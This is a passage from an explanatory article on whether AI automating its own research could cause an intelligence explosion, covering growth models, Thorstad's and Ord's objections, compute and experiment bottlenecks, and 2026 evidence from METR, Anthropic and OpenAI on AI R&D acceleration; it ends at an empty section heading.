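Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5% automated, the simulation reached a mathematical singularity within six years. This shows that, under their assumptions, a small amount of automation outside software can be enough to keep growth accelerating. It is not a prediction of infinite output in six years. As with the simpler model, the result depends on how well the assumptions hold at growth rates no economy has ever had.

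### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. In a model by Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and argues that they need correspondingly strong evidence.

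A curve that fits past rapid growth may not show when that growth will slow. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the growth of the world's population. The curve described past growth well, but it reached infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad expects a slowdown in AI mainly because ideas get harder to find. He cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which examined Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies devoted far more labour and money to it. Medicine shows a similar pattern. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation,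 produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers. An AI may have a better memory and read faster, but it will still find the easy improvements first.

Jones's law already includes this effect, however. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but r can still be above 1, as Moore's law shows. Transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times. If research productivity fell eighteen-fold while chips improved at a steady rate, research effort must have risen eighteen-fold, which is about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor counts, so r was around 5.

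That number does not apply directly to AI. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as labour, and that r would be lower if only labour increased. Chips also didn't design their successors, so a high r in chip research didn't create a self-amplifying loop. But the example shows that progress can accelerate despite a large fall in research productivity, if improvements add to the research workforce quickly enough.

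Thorstad could reply that r will not stay the same, and that even a slight decline in returns, compounded over many cycles, would eventually end the acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that r must at some point fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. The dispute is therefore about how far software can improve before that happens. The tenfold pace in their calculation requires software about 360 times as good as today's. According to Forethought, the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which amounts to roughly sixteen doublings, or more than 60,000-fold. A further 360-fold improvement would be large but not unprecedented, although developers were also adding people and computing power during the earlier period.

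Thorstad's objection is stronger against claims that acceleration would continue over many more orders of magnitude, because the evidence for these is often anecdotal. Thorstad points out that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when many easy ideas remained. Bostrom argued that an AI trained on a small collection of data could improve quickly by learning from a much larger one, such as the Library of Congress. That may be true, but the system could make this gain only once.

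Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can limit the whole process, however much everything else speeds up. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. There are no good data on which tasks will remain or how quickly AI will learn them, so this finding shows only that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth.

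### From more labour to greater intelligence

Even if r is above 1, the simplest form of the model describes only what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. The model needs a further step to get from a larger workforce to a more intelligent one, and nobody has measured that step well.

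If researchers reduce the computing power needed to run a model, they can run more copies of it, and the equation L = C · A holds exactly. If they reduce the computing power needed for training, they can train a more capable model with the same resources, but this does not directly increase the number of copies. To include training efficiency in the mathematical model, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling it contributes as much to research as doubling the number of researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable, and the available estimates of r depend on it because they are based on training efficiency.

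If one genius is worth more than any number of mediocre researchers, the model underestimates the effect of better training. But intelligence may also rise much more slowly than efficiency. Ho and Whitfill note that measuring progress by intelligence instead of efficiency could therefore lower r.

Thorstad argues that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power led only to linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs.

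The chess result depends partly on the rating scale. By design, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Intelligence has no agreed unit that would show which description is right. Genewein and colleagues likewise leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will make the capabilities of the most advanced systems grow linearly, exponentially or at some rate in between.

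If Thorstad is right, each step up in intelligence requires ten times as much effective compute as the one before. Intelligence still accelerates if software improvements reduce the compute needed both to run and to train AI, as in the accelerating case above. The first step then takes about 20 months, the second 13, the third 8, the fourth 5 and the fifth 3. In the steady case, each step takes about 25 months. In the fading case, the first takes 28 months and the second almost 36. Thorstad's point therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion if r stays above 1, but it makes any such explosion much less dramatic, because intelligence rises much more slowly than efficiency.

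It is unclear how many of these steps separate AGI from superintelligence. Two steps would take a little over five years even if progress were fading. If twenty were needed, efficiency would have to improve by a factor of 10²⁰, far more than any recorded improvement, and r would probably fall below 1 long before then.

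## Limits set by compute, experiments and time

The growth equation behind r includes only researchers as an input. AI research also needs chips for experiments, people for tasks AI cannot yet do, and time to train each new model. Chan and colleagues list these as frictions separate from diminishing returns, so any of them could hold back an intelligence explosion even if r is well above 1.

### Many researchers, the same chips

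A laboratory has to divide its chips between training new models, testing ideas and running the AI systems it already has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats these uses as separate inputs, because plenty of one may not make up for a shortage of another.

Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 30 large experiments a month. Its 300 human researchers propose 3,000 ideas a month and choose 30 to test. One in ten of those experiments leads to an improvement, so the laboratory makes three improvements a month. If 20 million AI researchers take over, they may propose 200 million ideas a month, but the chips can still test only 30. Even if every experiment the AI researchers choose succeeds, the laboratory makes 30 improvements a month, ten times as many as before, and adding researchers cannot raise that number.

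Economists describe this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu combine experimental compute, K, and research labour, L, into a single quantity of effective research effort:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ is the importance of compute relative to labour. The table shows how F changes as labour grows and compute stays fixed, if γ is one half and all three quantities start at 1. When σ is 1, F is the square root of the product KL.

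| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

If the number of researchers grows a millionfold while the number of chips stays fixed, research effort increases greatly when σ is 2 but less than doubles when σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu work out how the conditions for an explosion driven by software alone depend on σ, assuming a fixed stock of chips and AI that can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ equals 1, r must be higher, because research depends only partly on labour. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, r would have to exceed 3, which is equivalent to dividing r by three, the adjustment Ho and Whitfill considered. If σ is below 1, acceleration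 can continue without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, since a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

### Two readings of the same spending

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If compute can easily replace researchers, firms should respond by using far more of it per employee, and these firms did. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, which gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

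The second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. The number they can afford then depends on the ratio of experimental compute to training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Firms still spent a growing share of their money on experiments rather than wages, so they probably cannot do without the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

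More efficient software does not remove this second bottleneck. If an algorithm doubles what a chip can do, it doubles the power of both the experiments and the training runs they are meant to imitate, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each firm and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experimental compute. They relied on a report in The Information, a technology publication, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four firms in every year. In the second specification, this is almost the same as assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

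The first specification has better data, but it has problems too. If raw compute were the right thing to count, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, yet σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. The first estimate stayed above the threshold of 1 in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They still describe the results of the checks as qualitatively similar.

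The opposite results at least show that the main question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues read the evidence the same way. They conclude that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, and that nobody yet knows whether experiments do need this.

### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

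One reply to the compute bottleneck argument is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Developers already use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the performance of small models, to estimate a larger model's performance. If a laboratory could learn as much from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest training run as from full-size ones, it could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size run.

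This reply is weaker than it looks, because a thousandfold gain happens only once. Whitfill and Wu note that extrapolation of a fixed quality doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. The laboratory can run more experiments from the start, but that number still doesn't grow as its AI workforce grows. For the reply to work, AI researchers have to keep finding ways to predict large-scale results from ever smaller tests. Chan and colleagues consider better extrapolation plausible, but small tests could easily miss innovations that help mainly at large scale, as the Transformer did.

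A commenter on the forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* suggests that AI researchers could also choose a smaller training run, optimise for that size, and run many experiments close to it. They could still use more compute for the final model, though they might not get the full benefit. The commenter, who holds this view with low confidence, doubts that lessons from smaller but still large experiments would stop being useful so soon.

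By extension, each time software efficiency doubles, the laboratory could train a model as good as its current one with half the compute, then run twice as many experiments of that size. The number of experiments would grow with software efficiency, but the models would not get more intelligent. This would make Ord's labour explosion easier to sustain than an explosion in intelligence.

Choosing better experiments would also help, though in the example above it could bring only a tenfold gain. Research that avoids large experiments has no such limit. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI researchers could shift toward approaches that depend less on compute, or find algorithms that don't need experimental testing. A faster way to multiply matrices, for instance, is useful once someone has shown that it gives correct answers. It is unclear how much AI progress could come from such discoveries.

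Companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want data on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and the compute used to run AI systems that do research. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, which would measure substitution more directly than past spending data can.

### Tasks that stay at human speed

So far the argument has assumed that AI can do all the research. If people still have to do some of it, they can hold up the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 of them. If AI works ten times as fast as people, those 90 days shrink to nine and the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. If AI works a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times as fast. The ten days of human work remain however fast the AI becomes, so the total speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

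The human part also grows from 10% of the project's time to 92% when AI is a hundred times as fast. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, reviews several economic models with this pattern, in which steps that are hard to improve act as "weak links". In a model by Jones and Tonetti, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but human labour still holds back growth because it improves slowly and machines cannot easily replace it.

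A limit of ten would still allow enormous change, since a decade of progress could happen in a year. The limit also holds only while the human share stays at 10%. If better AI cuts that share to 5%, the limit rises to 20, and at 1% it is 100. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model in which better technology lets each chip supply more AI research labour and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Without the second effect, the first would soon run into the human bottleneck. The model leaves out experimental compute by design, so it cannot show whether AI progress would overcome both bottlenecks at once.

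In the model by Davidson and colleagues, too, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. For the 100-day project, this means that the limit has to keep rising ahead of the speed-up that AI has already achieved. Their model includes automation in both software and hardware research, so the result does not show that automating software research alone would be enough. The result also depends on AI continuing to automate the last remaining tasks. If a company's directors always spent a day deciding whether to approve the project's results, the speed-up could never exceed a hundredfold, even if AI did everything else instantly.

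### Experiments and training runs that take time

Faster chips can shorten an experiment whose steps must run in sequence, but extra chips cannot. For this reason, and because only so many researchers can usefully work together, Trammell adds a ceiling on research effort to the standard growth model. Better technology raises the ceiling. For example, Anthropic's agent teams coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more compute. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In his model, past data with an r above 1 are therefore not enough to predict an explosion, because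 they come from a time when a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than the ceiling did.

The longest delay in AI R&D now seems to be the training run, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues mention that a laboratory could avoid some of this wait by continuing to improve one model, through better tools and further training on specific skills, without starting again. More efficient training would also let a new model reach a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either method could achieve.

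Developers may prefer to use efficiency gains to build better models rather than to train them faster. If a training run takes three months and training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train an equally good model in six weeks or a better one in three months. Competition could push it towards the better model. Each new model would then be a larger improvement on the last, but the time between models would stay the same.

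### Progress in steps

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat AI progress as continuous, so that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. Ord argues that this assumption produces much of the explosive behaviour in the models. In practice, AI researchers have to finish a new system before it can help them, so ability rises in steps.

He compares this with the howl that builds up when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are too short to matter for most purposes, so a continuous model works well. But a pass round the AI research loop might take months or years.

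The difference shows up clearly in an example where the speed of improvement equals the square of present ability, or dA/dt = A². If A starts at 1, the continuous model reaches infinity after one unit of time. Now let each improvement take one full unit of time before anyone can use it:

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

Ability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It grows far faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps happen before any given date.

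Steps of fixed length therefore rule out a mathematical singularity, however quickly the gains grow. But AI might also shorten the steps. If T₁ is the generation time, or length, of the first pass, T₂ that of the second and so on, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on are the gains in ability from each pass, Ord's theorem states that a mathematical singularity occurs if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

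1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
2. ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

The first condition, which Ord names after Zeno, the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps, allows infinitely many passes to fit into a finite period. If the total time were infinite, only finitely many passes would happen before any given date. The second condition ensures that the gains from those passes add up to unlimited ability. With a finite total gain, ability would never exceed a ceiling, even after infinitely many passes.

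A mathematical singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, so the time per generation must shrink towards zero fast enough. If the generations take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the first hundred take about 5.2 years, but the total grows without limit, so there is no mathematical singularity. If they take one year, then a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, infinitely many fit into about 1.64 years.

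The conditions are independent, so exceeding one by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. Whether a mathematical singularity occurs depends almost entirely on how quickly the passes shorten. In one of Ord's examples, every pass multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current value, which is extremely fast growth, but the passes shorten too slowly for a singularity. In another, the passes shorten slightly faster, and this produces a singularity even though the gains keep getting smaller, with the hundredth pass adding only a hundredth as much as the first.

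### Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum

Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time needed for the next, satisfies both conditions. The speeds grow without bound, while the times in years have a finite total:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

The result depends on how strongly faster machines shorten the work. The roboticist Hans Moravec later used weaker assumptions. If the second, third and fourth generations of machines are two, three and four times as fast as the first, and so on, the series never reaches a mathematical singularity. If they are instead four, nine and sixteen times as fast, it would reach one in about 3.3 years, assuming the first step takes two years.

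Ord notes that there are limits to how quickly a new generation of faster chips can be produced. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The first four still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but every later one also takes three. The table compares the number of completed doublings in this case, in Solomonoff's original example and in a world where every doubling takes two years.

| Years after the start | Speed without feedback | Solomonoff's example | With a three-month minimum |
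|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | – | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |
| 8 | 16 | – | 2.1 million |

The original example and the one with a minimum are identical for the first 45 months, so nobody could tell from the speeds alone which was happening. Solomonoff's computers then become infinitely fast within three months, while the others settle into exponential growth, getting 16 times faster each year. Even with the minimum, a million-fold gain takes less than eight years, compared with about 40 years without feedback.

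Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI researchers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades, improving the main training of a language model takes months, and rewriting the code around a model may take seconds. An agent could rewrite its own code thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Rewriting code faster therefore does not remove the limit set by slower steps.

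Ord expects that an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. Progress starts as exponential growth at human speed. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can fall no further, growth might become exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, progress slows as the systems approach some upper limit. This path assumes that each generation improves ability by a constant proportion, and Ord allows for other paths.

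### Superintelligence without a mathematical singularity

The upper limit could be far above human level or close to it. Ord points out that even if it is far above, a particular explosion might stop sooner, at the limit of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data or the AI that started it. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any hyperbolic curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity, but say that nobody knows when those frictions would take effect in AI research. If progress levelled off before AI surpassed large groups of experts, an intelligence explosion could happen without producing superintelligence.

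A mathematical singularity would not guarantee superintelligence either, because its implications depend on what the model measures. If a system improves until it never fails, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100%. Ord makes the same point about the time horizon published by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, which rates systems by the length of tasks they can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but could still be worse than people at learning or creative work. Even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that is good at tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically.

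A period of accelerating progress would also not show that a mathematical singularity was coming. If AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, growth would be faster than exponential. Someone using the usual economic model would conclude that it was hyperbolic, but the same pattern, continued, never reaches infinity. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation, no measurement over a limited period can establish whether a singularity is coming. An r above 1 is therefore only limited evidence for the most extreme kind of explosion. He suggests that laboratories should also report their generation times, because how far those can fall matters at least as much as r.

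Superintelligence requires only a finite gain in ability. The earlier example based on Chalmers's argument reached superintelligence, a hundredfold gain, after 49 generations of 10% each. That would take just over twelve years at three months per generation, or about four years at one month. If each generation were 50% more intelligent than the last, twelve generations would be enough, taking three years at three months each. If the gains grew from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, growth would be faster than exponential, and eleven generations would be enough, taking less than three years even if each generation still took three months.

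## How much AI research AI does today

The growth models in the last two sections mostly start at full automation of AI R&D, which no company claims to have reached. But AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. In November 2026 METR concluded that one of those companies, Anthropic, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It is harder to tell whether AI contributes enough to start an intelligence explosion, partly because the published figures measure different things.

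### Share, speed-up and acceleration

People often confuse three quantities. The *share of work* is the fraction of AI R&D tasks that AI does, or of code that it writes. The *research speed-up* is how much more research the staff get done than they would without AI. The *acceleration of AI progress* is how much faster the models improve. An intelligence explosion is a dramatic increase in the third quantity, which can be much smaller than the first two.

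Suppose a research project takes 100 days without AI. Researchers spend 40 of those days writing code and 60 choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results. If AI does 90% of the coding almost instantly, it saves about 36 days. The project then takes 64 days, so research moves about 1.56 times as fast.

The company still has the same chips for experiments. If research effort is the square root of labour multiplied by compute, as in one of the cases above, it rises by only 25%. If half of the improvement in each new model comes from research and half from larger training runs, the models improve only 12.5% faster, even though AI does 90% of the coding in this example.

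AI can also have a large effect on research while doing only a small share of it. A system that wrote no code but reliably identified the most promising experiments could make a laboratory much faster, even if people did nearly all the work.

### What the companies report

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share was in the low single digits in January 2025. These percentages give a line of routine code the same weight as a line that makes a new training method work, and they don't measure decisions about what to build.

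Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads", which Chan and colleagues describe as completing work with only high-level human supervision. This share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, the futurist Ramez Naam notes that, by the same ratings, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of R&D tasks, but that Anthropic's chart shows none that it completed entirely by itself. AI's share of Anthropic's research is therefore over 90%, about a quarter or zero, depending on how much of a task AI must do for it to count. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures also depend on how accurately Claude rates its own work.

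OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still required human intervention.

According to *2027*, a post on the blog The Random Archivist, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for every human workday in August. Anthropic had about 30,000 research and engineering agents active at once on its main internal platform that month. These figures measure the agents' activity rather than their achievements, since an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much running time as one that finds an improvement.

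The same blog reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, it reports, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster. In the blog's account, neither gave a figure, so their remarks add little to the measurements from other companies.

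### How well agents do on research tasks

Companies also test their models on small pieces of AI R&D. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must speed up code that trains an AI model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up by a factor of about 3 and Claude Mythos Preview by a factor of 52, according to a summary by DEV Community. The Random Archivist reports that in a similar OpenAI test, GPT-6.2 Astra cut the training time of a small language model by 42.87% on average, making training 1.75 times as fast. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cut it by 14.59%.

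The results from the two companies are not comparable, because a badly optimised program leaves more room for improvement than a well-optimised one. A 52-fold speed-up on one piece of code also does not make AI research 52 times as fast, because a company's engineers will already have optimised the code for its largest training runs, and much of a research project is other work.

RSI Arena, an October 2026 experiment, tested a longer part of the process. It gave ten AI agents a budget for experiments and a base language model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. All ten agents turned the model into a working assistant. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median 76% of the gap between the base model and a reference assistant. Methods for this kind of training are widely published, so the experiment tested the agents' ability to carry out known techniques more than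 their ability to invent new ones.

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of software tasks. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and they depend heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

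METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but by May Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

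Naam argues that such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compares them with OpenAI's data on how often its models completed tasks from its own research without human help. For the newest models, which METR had not measured directly, he estimates the time horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. He uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that the time horizon roughly doubles with every five extra points.

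| Kind of task | Model | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's coding tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours |
| METR's tasks, estimated from the index | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 4 hours |
| METR's tasks, estimated from the index | GPT-6 Astra | about 11 hours |
| OpenAI's own research tasks | OpenAI's models, January to July 2026 | about 15 minutes |

OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time, even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, a project in which ten steps all have to succeed has a 22% chance of success. At 99% per step, it would have a 90% chance. The real odds are probably better, since agents that notice a mistake can try again, but the calculation shows why people still have to check the work.

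Naam accepts that OpenAI's tasks and METR's differ too much for an exact comparison, but he thinks the gap is too large for those differences to explain. He also notes that July's results were similar to the seven-month average. That flat trend may be misleading. If researchers gave the models harder or vaguer tasks as the models improved, the success rate could have stayed the same while ability rose.

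In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, academic researchers (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether agents can handle a research question without step-by-step instructions. They gave agents unpublished research questions intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two case studies are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the pattern fits other evidence that AI is better at research engineering than at judging what makes a good study.

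This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, the group of Claude agents that far outperformed two people on an AI safety problem. That problem came with a score, so the agents could try many ideas and see which ones worked, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to produce research that would convince experts.

Judgement may be improving too. The Random Archivist describes a benchmark called TasteVal, which tests how well AI chooses experiments. Measured by how much experimental compute the AI's choices are worth, performance had recently doubled about every three months. On a stricter measure, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget, the doubling time was 14.6 months. Both show progress, but they would lead to very different forecasts.

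### How much more researchers get done

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, according to gentic.news. By October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

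METR regards the October answers as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's reasons. The answers came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and respondents put little effort into answering. Even if the answers were accurate, employees could be much more productive without speeding up the company as much, because their experiments still have to wait for chips.

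People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They expected AI to cut the time needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

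The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence of how much today's much more capable systems help. The error in the programmers' estimates matters more here. In a later survey of AI use, METR (2026) cited an average overestimate of 40 percentage points and noted that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than field experiments. METR still considers surveys useful because companies can run them cheaply and ask about work that benchmarks do not cover.

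The same problem affected a safety judgement in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey in its section on automated R&D. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI R&D could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

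Another approach is to estimate the speed-up from how much code researchers produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that coding agents alone have therefore more than doubled the speed of research. In a simple model where, for illustration, each 1% increase in code raises research output by a third of 1%, eight times as much code doubles output. Kwa's conclusion assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before, but AI can easily produce more lines than a task needs. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

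### Whether the models are improving faster

The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on staff numbers and training compute, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

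METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to findings quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The findings apply to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

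The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Infobae reports METR's warning that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

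Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration were lower, at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. These figures and METR's 1.9 do not show the pace rising month by month, because much of the difference arose from METR including newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

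METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. The pace has risen to 1.9 times its earlier level, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.72. If the guess is right, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times its earlier level, so AI's help multiplied it by about 1.6. This calculation assumes that the effects of different causes add together, and METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain. AI contributed mostly by assisting people rather than by doing work entirely by itself.

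AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time developers began to focus on reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new training method can therefore almost double the pace. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so that change cannot alone explain METR's result, but a newer method could have had a similar effect. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

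Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to protect confidential information that might help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He also accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

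METR compared the public risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### The companies' thresholds

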